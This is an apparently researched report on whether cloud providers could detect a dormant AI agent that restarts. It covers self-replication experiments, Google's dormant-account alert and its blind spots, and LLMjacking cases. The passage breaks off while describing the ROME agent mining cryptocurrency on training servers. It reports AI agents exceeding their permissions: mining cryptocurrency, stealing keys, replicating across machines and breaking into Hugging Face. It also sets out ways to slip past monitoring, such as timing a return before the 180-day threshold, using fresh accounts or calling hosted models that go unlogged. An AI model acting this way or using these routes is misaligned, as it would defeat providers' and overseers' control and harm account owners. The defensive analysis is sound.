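# Can cloud and GPU providers detect a dormant AI agent that starts running again?

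## What a dormant agent is and what a cloud company can record

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets the model choose one action after another. The model is a large file of numbers called weights. Running it to produce output, called inference, usually takes a graphics processor, or GPU. Many organisations rent GPUs from a compute provider, a company that rents out computers, GPUs or hosted AI models. An agent that had escaped its developer's control might well run on rented machines like these.

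A dormant agent is an AI agent whose files or credentials remain on a computer or in an account while it runs no model and takes no action. Reactivation is the moment it starts using a model again, on its own GPUs or through someone else's service. Whether a provider could recognise reactivation depends on what it records, which is mostly what it can observe from outside its customers' machines.

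Businesses already have dormant agents in a more ordinary sense. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180, but they still had their credentials. Outsiders could start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers a program without checking who sent the request. One firm's customers are not a random sample, and some of these agents ran on a monthly or quarterly schedule. Still, idle agents with working credentials are evidently common on company systems.

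A "sleeper agent" is a model that runs and behaves normally until a trigger appears. Unlike a dormant agent, which uses no computing time, a sleeper agent uses it throughout, so usage records exist for the whole period. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes one that the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos made by altering ten neurons in a model of eight billion parameters. It worked on a server repair for three turns, then met a "connection refused" error and told the terminal to download and run an outside script.

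Much security monitoring misses dormant agents because it looks for ongoing activity, such as a process that keeps contacting an outside address, a GPU under load at odd hours, or a steady flow of data out of a network. During the pause, the only traces are a file on a disk, a small storage charge or an unused key, and these look the same whether a customer forgot them or an intruder left them. If the pause lasts several months, the provider may also have deleted its logs of the original break-in, so investigators would see the restart but not what led to it. The restart itself, however, is a sharp change. An account that used no AI for six months and then uses a lot departs further from its own past behavior than a busy account that gets slightly busier.

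### Three forms of reactivation

The first form is loading stored weights onto rented or hijacked GPUs. The agent, or a timer it left behind, starts a GPU machine or takes over one that is already on, reads the weights from disk into GPU memory, and launches a serving program that keeps the model loaded and answers requests. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) took up about 119 GB and ran on two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. Smaller ones ran on a single A100 at $1 to $2 an hour.

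The provider might see a new server, a new charge, and a jump in GPU memory use and power draw. Air and colleagues list four signals of a self-replicating agent: large file transfers, unusual GPU utilisation, new serving processes and network scanning. A reactivated agent does not have to transfer large files or scan the network, because its copy is already in place. It would still use a GPU and run a serving process, but legitimate AI customers do both all day. The stored copy can also be very small. In some of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, instead of copying them from its original machine. A dormant agent could do the same and store only a script and a key. In that case, a search of disks for model files would find nothing.

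An agent can also call a hosted model with an account or key instead of using GPUs of its own. The provider already runs the model for many customers at once, so one more caller barely changes the GPU readings. The request records show which key or service account (a cloud identity used by software instead of a person) made the call, when, from what address, and how much it cost. If the key has been unused for months, this is probably the clearest trace of the three.

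The faintest signal comes from a small program on an ordinary CPU server that calls a model at another company. The cloud provider sees a cheap machine exchanging encrypted traffic with a well-known address, as many customer-service bots do. The model company sees the requests but can't see the machine's disk or history, so each company has only part of the evidence.

Attackers can use stolen credentials or exposed servers to run AI models at someone else's expense, which security researchers call LLMjacking. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec caught a campaign in which an AI agent ran this way. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the agent tried to use a decoy AI server that Symantec had set up. The agent's instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and its victims paid for the computing and the model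 usage. People built and launched this agent, and nothing suggests that it had been dormant, but a similar program could be left on a server for months and started again.

### Where the concern comes from

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published "The Rogue Replication Threat Model". It describes a scenario in which agents escape human control, obtain money, buy computing power, run more copies of themselves, and spread the copies over many concealed clusters of machines so that no authority can shut them all down. METR thought that agents which used known anonymity methods competently could probably hide most of those clusters, but it gave the threat lower priority than other risks. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, describes work on risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring, but lists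 no separate stream for replication.

A dormant agent is even better hidden than a concealed cluster, because the cluster still draws power and sends traffic, while a stored copy does neither. Idle copies could also stay in reserve and start only after someone had shut down the active ones.

AI companies have also relaxed their formal rules on replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had dropped it from those thresholds by 2026, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

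AI agents have meanwhile become better at self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines this as an agent deploying a complete working replica (weights, application code and runtime environment) on other machines without human supervision. By that standard, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported an early success in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. Their agent, running on a 32-billion-parameter model, had a 70% success rate, but they gave it direct access to the target machine. Air and colleagues required the agent to break in first by finding a flaw in a web application, extracting a password and logging in. It then had to copy the model across and get the copy to answer a request. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's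 Claude Opus 4.6, which copied another model's weights because it had no access to its own, succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. In a separate trial, one prompt started a chain of copies across rented machines in Canada, the US, Finland and India that took 2 hours 41 minutes.

These targets were easy. Each had a single simple flaw, no intrusion detection and a login password stored where the application could reach it, and the prompt specified what to attack and copy. The researchers think that finding reachable, exploitable servers with suitable GPUs is the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A dormant agent whose copy is already in place got past that bottleneck before it paused. To restart, it needs only the last two of their eight milestones, starting the server and getting an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 completed both in 29 of the 35 runs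 in which it had transferred the weights.

Anthropic published a study of replication on household devices on 12 October 2026. According to *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a detailed Czech account on volny.centrum.cz, the researchers spread one 26-billion-parameter model over fifteen cheap Android TV boxes with 1 to 4 GB of memory each. A model named GLM-5.2 completed the whole cycle, from breaking into a device to making a further copy, but on emulated devices whose debugging port required no login. Mint's *From smart TVs to ovens* notes that the experiments do not establish that such replication is happening in the real world. They do show a limit on what cloud companies could detect, because a copy on a TV box in someone's home appears in no provider's records unless it calls a hosted model.

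*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes much further and holds that reliable replication would make monitoring API calls (requests to hosted models) and shutting down servers ineffective. That may be true of a whole population of copies, but it does not follow for a single copy on a rented GPU, because the machine's owner can still meter its use and turn it off.

News searches on 5 December 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of a dormant agent starting to run again. The searches were not exhaustive, and a provider that missed a reactivation would have nothing to announce. But other sources also suggest that this has not happened. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) counts AI systems breaking into computers and breaking out of their test environments as having happened, and full escape as still hypothetical. The persistent AI botnet that Anthropic's chief executive Dario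 Amodei warned of in September 2026 was a forecast for the following 6 to 12 months. Some people speculated that a superintelligence caused the outages that hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US aviation in November, but IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

### What the provider's records hold

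*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of what compute providers know about their customers, based on privacy policies, public data and interviews with providers. The paper is about whether cloud companies could help enforce rules on very large AI models, but its inventory serves equally well for a dormant agent. The table follows that inventory and adds the control-plane log, which records administrative requests on an account.

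| Layer | What it holds | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card, IP addresses, device identifiers, times of access | Who is really using the account; customers can fake much of this, and a stolen account shows its true owner's details |
| Billing | Type of hardware and hours of use | What the hardware did in those hours |
| Control-plane log | Creation of servers, keys and service accounts; changes of permission | Events inside a server that is already running |
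| Network flows | Volume, timing, source and destination of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Hypervisor and GPU measurements | Power draw, processor utilisation, memory traffic | Which model is running, for whom and why |
| Code and data | Normally nothing | The prompts, the weights and the agent's instructions |

The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical computer among several customers. It lets the provider measure a customer's system from the layer beneath it, without reading its files.

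Billing records are the hardest to falsify. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to alter them. But the records don't always show whether a machine is in use. Providers rent some machines by the second or the hour and reserve others for days or months, and a reserved GPU costs the same whether it is idle or busy. An agent that starts running again on a machine its victim has reserved may therefore add nothing to the bill. Its activity would appear in power draw, which is considerably higher under load than at rest, and in utilisation readings, which only some providers collect. A customer can disguise both measurements by changing how the work runs, though this would probably slow it down.

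The bottom row of the table matters most for identification. Providers do not usually inspect customers' code or data, and their terms of service restrict it. So a provider can learn that an idle account has begun running something that looks like inference and still be unable to tell a returning agent from a customer's new chatbot. Heim and colleagues write that cutting off an account is highly feasible and routine, but that cutting off a particular model for dangerous behavior, such as a worm-like AI system, was not possible in 2024 without looking at code or data. They hoped that confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps a customer's memory unreadable even to the provider, might one day let customers prove selected facts about their work without revealing the rest.

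The paper's optimism about detection also concerns workloads far larger than a dormant agent. It proposes ignoring the vast majority of workloads and looking at the few customers large enough to train a leading model. The US reporting threshold it discusses, 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. The agents in the replication experiments ran on one or two GPUs, so this filter would miss them. The paper's definition of a compute provider also excludes hosted-model services, which the second and third forms of reactivation rely on. The paper is good evidence that the records exist, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use them to identify a small agent.

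### Measuring an alarm

Anomaly detection means flagging activity that departs from a baseline, which is what is normal for an account, a machine or a group of customers. What gets flagged depends heavily on the baseline. An account that has done nothing for six months looks abnormal as soon as it does anything if the provider compares it with its own past, but it may look ordinary if the provider compares it with thousands of other idle accounts, some of which become active again every week for mundane reasons.

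Two numbers describe the detector itself. The detection rate is the share of real cases that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. A third number describes the world: the base rate, or how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. Together they determine precision, the share of alerts that are correct:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [(detection rate × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

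The numerator is the share of examined cases that produce correct alerts, and the denominator is the share that produce any alert. When the base rate is tiny, false positives can far outnumber correct alerts, so a detector that performs very well in tests may send its operators mostly false alarms. Heim and colleagues raised a similar concern about GPU workload classifiers, which had reached about 95% accuracy in research settings. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

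Nobody knows the base rate of reactivated agents, and without a confirmed case, researchers can measure a detection rate only on imitations. Of the three inputs, a provider could work out only the false-positive rate today, by running a candidate alarm over ordinary customers and counting how often it goes off.

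## Google Cloud's alert for long-unused accounts that start using AI services

At least one commercial product already compares an account with its own past in this way. Security Command Center, Google Cloud's security dashboard for customers, includes an alert named "Initial Access: Dormant Service Account Activity in AI Service". It goes off when a service account that has long been idle does something in one of Google's AI services. "Initial access" is the security industry's term for an intruder's first entry. An AI agent that kept a key and came back months later could look much like such an intruder in the logs, though Google's description of the alert does not mention escaped AI agents.

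### From log entry to alert

The alert comes from Event Threat Detection, a service that checks a customer's logs against a set of rules as new entries arrive. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection*, the AI rule reads Admin Activity logs, which are Google's version of the control-plane log. Customers can't turn these logs off, so an intruder can't disable the rule by stopping the log. A service account counts as dormant after more than 180 days of inactivity, as in Google's general rule for dormant accounts. The alert has High severity by default.

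The rule depends on knowing when an account was last used. Google records when each service account and each key last authenticated, meaning that it proved its identity in a call to a Google API. A sample in Google Cloud's *View recent usage for service accounts and keys* shows an account that last authenticated on 9 February 2021, 147 days before the record ends on 6 July, so the account would not yet count as dormant. Storing a single date takes little space, and a provider that kept it could detect six months of inactivity even after deleting the detailed logs from before the pause.

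Google does not confirm that the alert uses this record. The record omits requests made with an API key (a string that a program attaches to its requests) when that key is tied to a service account. If the alert does use the record, an account used daily through such a key could look idle.

A single logged action in an AI service is apparently enough to trigger the alert for a dormant account. Google mentions no minimum amount of activity and no check of GPU use. Google Cloud's *Initial Access* page describes a general version of the alert that covers any Google Cloud service. This version lists the service account, the service it used and the specific method (command) it called. A sample record also includes the caller's IP address and region and a pointer to the log entry. In the sample, Google created the alert 66 seconds after the logged action. This fits Google's claim that the detection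 service works in near-real time, although one sample can't establish its usual speed.

The AI version probably has the same fields, and a customer couldn't tell from them whether the caller was a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent.

Google advises the alert's recipient to ask the service account's owner whether they performed the action. If they did not, the recipient should consider deleting the account, replacing its keys, and looking for unfamiliar servers and accounts. For alerts about AI services, Google Cloud provides guidance it calls informal, which recommends disabling a suspect account first and deleting it only when that is safe. This process depends on the owner's answer, but if nobody has used an account for six months, the person who set it up may have left the company, and nobody else may know what it was for.

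### Model calls that the rule probably misses

The choice of log may matter more than the 180 days. Admin Activity logs record changes to a customer's setup. On Google's AI platform, these include uploading a model, deploying it to an endpoint (an address where it answers requests), and creating a training job, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. Google records requests to an already deployed model in the Data Access logs, which are off by default. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* puts `generateContent`, a command that gets output from a hosted model, in the same category.

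Together, these pages suggest that a dormant account that becomes active again and only sends prompts to a hosted model would not trigger the alert, even after a year of inactivity. Turning on the Data Access logs would not help by itself, because Google does not list them as a source for this rule. A customer could export the logs to a database and search for long gaps in activity, an approach Google suggests for building rules it doesn't offer. The actual rule may be broader than its description, but Google has not published a test that would show whether it is.

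If the description is accurate, whether the rule triggers depends on how the agent restarts. An agent that deploys its weights through Google's AI platform creates administrative log entries and should trigger the alert. If it rents an ordinary GPU server instead, the entries belong to Google's computing service and should trigger the general dormant-account rule. If it launches a serving program on a machine that is already running, the account's setup does not change, so neither rule would trigger.

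This rule seems likely to miss an agent that calls a hosted model with an old key, even though such an agent would probably leave the clearest trace in a provider's records. Some of these calls, such as those made with Google's "express mode" keys, do not go through a customer's project and produce no Data Access log that the customer can read.

The rule also covers only service accounts that customers manage. An agent that had stolen an employee's login would fall outside it.

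### Who receives the alert

Event Threat Detection writes the alert to the customer's Security Command Center, where the customer's permission settings determine who can view or edit it. The sample record lists the customer's security and technical contacts. Google does not document sending a copy to its own abuse staff, although they may well have private checks.

Only some customers get this alert, because Event Threat Detection comes with the Premium tier and apparently with Enterprise, the tier above it. Premium adds threat detection to the Standard tier, which Google Cloud describes as best for customers with minimal security requirements.

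This arrangement works best when an agent has hidden in someone else's account, because the victim gets a warning if it has the right tier and somebody reads the alerts. If the agent or a human accomplice opened the account, the agent is effectively the customer, and any alert would go to a dashboard it controls. Google writes Admin Activity logs for all its customers, so it could presumably run the same comparison on every account, whatever the tier. It is not publicly known whether Google does this.

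Google's documentation gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or frequency for the alert. The alert's High rating probably reflects how much damage an intruder could do with the account, and customers can't read it as the likelihood that an intruder is there.

### Choosing a threshold

Security companies disagree about how long an account must be inactive before its return is suspicious. Help Net Security's *Gateways to havoc* notes that no period is universally accepted and that 90 days is a common starting point. Oort sells software that monitors logins across a company's systems. By default, its *Access From Dormant Non-Human Identity* check flags a software account that signs in after 30 days without a successful sign-in on any connected service. The check works with Amazon's cloud, GitHub, Okta and several other systems, and Oort suggests reviewing the results weekly or setting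 up notifications.

Palo Alto Networks' Cortex security software has an alert called *Authentication Attempt From a Dormant Account*, which is triggered when someone tries to log in to a user account that has been unused for a year or more. Palo Alto Networks rates the alert "informational", or "low" if the account tries to reach a sensitive server. It advises investigators to consider harmless explanations, such as a user returning from a long leave of absence, which may be why the rating is so far below Google's. Leave wouldn't explain a long gap in a service account's activity, though a job that runs once a year might.

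A short threshold catches agents that pause only briefly, but it also catches more routine work. A program that runs every quarter would trigger a 30-day rule four times a year but would never trigger a 180-day rule. A program that runs once a year would trigger both rules each time. In Arrakis Security's sample of company agents, raising the threshold from 60 days to 180 would have removed only about two-fifths of the agents that could set off an alarm by restarting. The number of false alarms depends on how many of them restart, which these figures don't measure.

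A long threshold produces fewer alarms, but an agent can evade it by returning sooner. Google publishes its threshold, so an agent or its operator could plan to return on day 179. A timer might also make one harmless call every few months. If authentication alone counts as activity, as Google's usage record suggests, the account would never become dormant. The rule is therefore better at catching intruders who haven't planned around it.

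Customers can avoid part of this trade-off by dealing with idle accounts before they are used again. The security scanning tool Prowler has a check, *Service account was used within the configured maximum unused period*, that finds Google service accounts with no recorded use in the past 180 days, a period customers can change. Google Cloud's *Tools to understand service account usage* describes a tool that lists accounts unused for 90 days. Disabling those accounts would make a dormant agent's stored key useless, without anyone having to work out what a restart meant. But it is hard to know which accounts are safe to disable, because some belong to the quarterly and yearly jobs.

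### Google's other AI alerts

Google Cloud lists eight general alerts for its AI services. One covers dormant accounts, one covers access from an unusual location, one covers unusual API methods, and five cover suspicious cases of one account acting through another. Google says the API-method alert includes activity that "has not been seen in a while", without specifying how long, so it might catch an agent that returns after less than 180 days. The alert has Low severity by default, so a busy security team could easily leave it unread.

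About 60 further alerts concern AI agents that customers run on Agent Runtime, Google's hosting service for agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a monitoring program that collects information while the agent runs and checks for signs such as searches for passwords, attempts to escape the agent's container, or cryptocurrency mining. Other alerts use logs to detect port scanning and unauthorised requests. None of the alerts depends on how long the agent was idle. They might catch a reactivated agent that immediately started searching for passwords, but not one that only answered prompts, and they would not cover a copy on an ordinary rented server. The monitoring program also keeps no data unless it reports an incident, so investigators could not use it later to reconstruct a restart that had seemed harmless.

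Microsoft has an alert that flags an AI resource when its volume of requests and responses doesn't fit its history. Google's dormancy rule doesn't measure volume. Another Microsoft alert flags changes in how users and programs reach the resource, such as new IP ranges or login methods. Microsoft warns that this second alert may go off for valid requests.

### Four invented accounts

Suppose four service accounts each deploy a model on Google's AI platform today, an action that Google always logs. The table shows what Google's rule would do, and what would happen if the thresholds of Oort and Palo Alto Networks applied to the same accounts. Those two companies' rules actually apply to logins in other systems.

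| History of the account | Google, over 180 days | Oort, 30 days | Palo Alto Networks, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent for 200 days | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Silent for 100 days | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Light use every week | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Opened three days ago | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

Google designed the rule for cases like the account that was silent for 200 days, and the customer would get a High severity alert. The customer would probably get only one such alert, because the account's first action ends its period of inactivity. Even if the customer missed that alert, the account would no longer count as dormant when the agent continued working. The result would probably be different if the account had only sent prompts to a hosted model.

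The account that was silent for 100 days falls 80 days short of Google's 180-day threshold. An agent that paused for three months would therefore not trigger the alert, even if it did nothing to evade it.

Weekly activity on the lightly used account keeps restarting the inactivity period. An agent hiding there could go from ten requests a week to ten thousand without triggering the rule, because the rule measures only the gap before an action. Microsoft's volume alert would be better suited to this account, and to theft of model access that shows up as a sudden jump in use.

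A newly opened account has no earlier activity to compare against. Oort explicitly skips accounts created in the last 30 days, and a three-day-old account cannot meet Google's threshold of 180 days of inactivity. Google doesn't explain how it treats an account created 200 days ago and never used. An agent with money or a stolen payment card could avoid every dormancy rule described here by returning through a newly opened account, even if its own files had been in storage for a year.

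## Stolen accounts used for AI models: sudden usage and how it was noticed

A provider can measure how much an account uses once it becomes active, rather than how long it was silent. The best real-world evidence comes from LLMjacking, the theft of access to AI models. In some of these thefts, an account that had never used AI ran up a huge bill within hours. An agent that resumed work with an old key could cause a similar jump in usage. But the thieves mostly wanted to resell the access, so they had a reason to use as much as they could before someone cut them off, and a returning agent might not.

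### From one break-in to a resale market

The security company Sysdig named the technique "LLMjacking" in May 2024. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) describes how intruders broke into a server through a flaw in its web software, stole Amazon cloud credentials from it, and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models. They also had a script that tested which AI services a stolen key could reach. Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, though no victim had reported a bill of that size.

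Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) reported that there were more attackers and that their methods had changed. Early intruders had used models already available to the account, while later ones tried to enable models the victim had never used. According to CyberInsider, Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, on 11 July 2024. Sysdig also raised its estimate of the possible cost to over $100,000 a day for the most advanced models.

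Resale then became a business. Techzine reports that decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that Pillar Security traced to a chain of suppliers and sellers. Morin (2026) notes in *LLMjacking* that buyers no longer need any technical skill. Jamie Collier of Google Threat Intelligence Group told journalists that his colleagues had seen only a handful of incidents at the start of 2026 and now saw an ecosystem, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). The group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published their findings in *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026.

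### The measured cases

The largest surge in Google's findings involved Jet Night, a service that sells supposedly unlimited access to leading AI models for about $60 a month. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that someone supplying Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, and Google's researchers think this was probably because victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys. The outages are only indirect evidence that victims noticed. Help Net Security does not report what alerted the victim of the surge or when, so the victim may have found out during those eight hours or well afterwards.

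According to Infosecurity Magazine, Mandiant also saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations had lost $1 million in total before access was revoked. At $100,000 a day, losing $1 million would take ten days. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures may come from different victims, but it suggests that some thefts could have continued for days at a rate that any spending alarm should catch.

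CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in more detail. An intruder with a long-lived access key tried to call models on a cloud service and got error messages, one of them because the account had never filed a required form describing its intended use. The intruder obtained administrator rights, probably filed the form through the service's website, and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Throttling (an automatic limit on the rate of requests) then reduced the flow to a small number. The requests varied widely in length, model and region, so CrowdStrike concluded that most probably came from a reseller's customers.

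Throttling limited the damage, but it isn't the same as detection, because a rate limit rejects excess requests whether they come from the account's owner or a thief, and it can do so without anyone reading a log. CrowdStrike does not say who noticed the intrusion or how long that took. Shivam points out in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* that CrowdStrike also does not give a final bill.

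Of these cases, a decoy account from 2024 comes closest to a key being used after a pause. The security company Permiso deliberately leaked a key to its own Bedrock account on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. According to SC Media, Amazon flagged the leaked key the same day, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when the account received 75,000 prompts in two days. Amazon noticed the key so early because it was public, and a dormant agent would presumably keep its key private. An ordinary customer would also have disabled the key after the warning, but Permiso left it working to see what would happen. Amazon objected that the test deliberately ignored good security practice.

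Only one of the cases involved AI agents that used stolen access to keep themselves running. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that agents built with Artex, an open-source security testing tool, began stealing keys from exposed AI applications on 3 October 2026. The agents checked that the keys worked, added them to a shared pool, and used the pool for the model calls they needed to find more keys. Amazon disrupted the campaign on 5 November, after the agents had sent its decoy servers requests containing their own working memory. The campaign as a whole came to light because the agents contacted these servers, though some victims may have noticed strange charges on their own accounts. As with the agent that Symantec caught, people launched these agents, and there is no sign of a dormant period.

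The table sets out what these accounts report about how each case was noticed.

| Case | What raised the alarm | Who noticed | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 500,000 calls, nearly $1 million | Not reported | Probably the victim | Not reported |
| Over $100,000 in a day | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported, but some victims lost $1 million first |
| Nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes | Not reported; throttling cut the flow | Not reported | Not reported |
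| Decoy account with a leaked key | The key's appearance on GitHub | Amazon | The same day, about 40 days before heavy use |
| Agents living on pooled keys | Requests to decoy servers | Amazon | About a month |

In both cases with a known alarm, the alarm was unrelated to the amount of use. The three largest surges were easy to see in principle, but the reports don't establish that a bill or a usage alarm led to their discovery.

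### How an alarm decides what is too much

Google recommends budget limits, spending alerts and caps on requests to each model, according to Infor.pl. Each of these tools has a different baseline.

The baseline for a spending alert is a sum that someone at the company chose. A company that normally spends $5,000 a month on AI might set an alert at $10,000. If the whole loss in the Jet Night case fell within the eight hours, the intruder was spending about $125,000 an hour and would have spent $10,000 in roughly five minutes. The alert would help only if the charges reached the billing system quickly and somebody acted on it. An hour's delay would cost another $125,000. Companies without an alert may learn of the theft from the monthly invoice, which Infor.pl calls a late alarm signal. Even then, the accounts department may mistake the charge for a colleague's overspending, and Morin advises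 companies to have their security staff review unexpected AI costs as well.

Quotas and rate limits compare usage with a set capacity. They have to be high enough for the customer's busiest legitimate hour, so at quieter times an intruder can use a lot without reaching them. If a thief uses up the whole quota, the company's own AI tools stop working, and an employee who looks into why may find the theft. An intruder who uses little and stays within the quota doesn't cause this failure.

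Requests for a higher quota can also expose an intruder. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who entered a company's Google Cloud account, switched on an AI service, requested a larger quota of NVIDIA RTX 6000 GPUs, and started several large servers. The provider receives such requests, so it has a record of them even if the victim never checks the account's logs. An agent that wanted to load its own weights onto rented GPUs might have to make the same request, unless the account already had a suitable quota, because accounts that have never used GPUs often have little or no quota for them.

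An alarm can also compare an account with its own history, as Microsoft's volume alert does. Shivam lists changes to look for: a sudden rise in requests, unfamiliar models or regions, and activity outside business hours. This comparison works best where past use is steady or absent. Many companies are still adding AI to their products, and a sensitive alarm would also flag the legitimate jumps in use that can occur overnight when they release something new.

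### Why a single valid call proves little

Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking* reproduces an analysis of a theft on Amazon's cloud, published in September 2026 by FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet. An intruder with a leaked administrator key created a new user, subscribed it to one or more AI models and began calling them. According to FortiGuard, the service cannot distinguish a model call made with a stolen but valid identity from one made by the owner. The service checks whether the key is genuine and whether it has permission to use the model. A stolen key passes both checks, so the service processes the call.

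FortiGuard warns against treating even an account's first use of AI as proof of theft, since companies often try new services. It recommends acting only when a second signal accompanies the first use, such as a newly created identity, an unfamiliar network address, attempts to find out what the account can do, or a run of refused requests. Amazon's control-plane log, CloudTrail, can show the order of these events. The details of each model request go in a separate log that is off by default, much as at Google.

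Security companies have turned this advice into detection rules. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) flags cases where a long-lived key is used to list the available models and then call one within 15 minutes. Most legitimate programs on Bedrock use short-lived credentials, so this combination is unusual. According to the guidance published with the rule on Detection.FYI, developers exploring the models for the first time can also trigger it, and investigators should check whether the call was isolated or part of a burst.

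A returning agent might produce few of these second signals. Suppose it starts running again on a company server where it has been stored for months, and calls a model with a key that the company's own software once used. The network address is familiar, the identity is old, and the key already has permission. If the agent kept a record of which model it used before, it doesn't need to list the available models. The long period of inactivity may be the only unusual sign, so a rule like Google's for dormant accounts could usefully supplement a usage alarm.

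The strongest signal in Google's cases was the activation of AI services, which came before the first model call. In several of Mandiant's investigations, the victim's AI services were off when the intruder broke in, and the intruder turned them on. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical security event. The intruder in CrowdStrike's case also had to get past the missing form before the surge in usage could begin, and the service logged that step.

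This kind of signal doesn't depend on how many calls an agent makes. Even an agent that planned to make one call a day would have to switch the service on, and a company that uses no AI could easily investigate every activation. But the signal is absent where a company already uses hosted models every day. An agent looking for a place to resume work may well prefer such an account, or may already have a key for one.

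### Comparing a resale operation with one agent

The Jet Night supplier made at least 500,000 calls in at most eight hours, or 62,500 calls an hour. Suppose a single reactivated agent calls a model once every 30 seconds while it works through a task. It makes 120 calls an hour:

62,500 ÷ 120 ≈ 520

The theft therefore generated calls at about 520 times the rate of one agent. Running day and night, the agent would need about 174 days to match the supplier's calls from one working day.

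Whether anyone could notice 120 extra calls an hour depends on the account's normal usage. In an account that used no AI, even a simple alarm could catch them. For a company that normally makes 1,000 calls an hour, they are a 12% rise, which could easily be due to a busy afternoon. At 100,000 calls an hour the rise is 0.12%, and no alarm based on total volume could detect it without constant false alarms. A separate baseline for each key would help if the agent used an otherwise idle key.

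The cost per call can change this result. Nearly $1 million for 500,000 calls is just under $2 a call, which suggests long prompts to expensive models. The actual cost per call may have been lower, because Infor.pl's account doesn't make clear whether all the charges came from those eight hours. An agent that paid $2 a call would spend $240 an hour, or $5,760 a day, and would take the company in the earlier example past its $10,000 alert within two days. At 2 cents a call, an assumed price for shorter prompts to a cheaper model, it would spend about $58 a day. That would add roughly $1,700 a month to the usual $5,000, which is too little to trigger the alert.

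An agent that started many copies at once would be much easier to notice. About 520 copies on one account, each working at the same pace, would match the Jet Night surge. If each copy had its own stolen account, no single victim would see more than 120 calls an hour. A provider that hosted many of those accounts could look for similar behavior across them, but the victims could not.

The published cases are of little use for estimating how often small, steady misuse goes unnoticed, because researchers mostly learn about thefts that somebody has already found. The Artex campaign is a partial exception. It continued for about a month, and Amazon learned of it through decoys that the agents happened to contact. It is not known how many calls the agents made with each stolen key, so it is unclear whether they made too few to trigger usage alarms or whether nobody had set any.

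A restart that caused a surge as large as those in these thefts, however, would stand out in billing and request records within minutes. A provider could cap it automatically, though some victims still lost $1 million before anyone acted. The provider could stop the usage without knowing that the caller was an AI agent, because revoking the key works equally well against an agent and a human thief. But it would probably record the incident as ordinary theft and have no reason to look for a copy of the agent stored elsewhere.

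## Two incidents in which AI agents used computers without permission

In two other incidents, investigators established that AI agents had acted without permission. An agent in training on Alibaba Cloud mined cryptocurrency on its developers' GPUs, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of these agents had been dormant, and an agent that quietly resumed work would probably be much less active. But their developers had far fuller records than a cloud company has about a customer, and the published accounts show which records triggered the alarm and how long it took to trace it to an agent.

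### ROME and the firewall on Alibaba Cloud

ROME is a language model that carries out long programming tasks as an agent. Its developers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced it. The model attempted tasks in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and the training strengthened whatever behavior led to success.

Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security rule violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal parts of the network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

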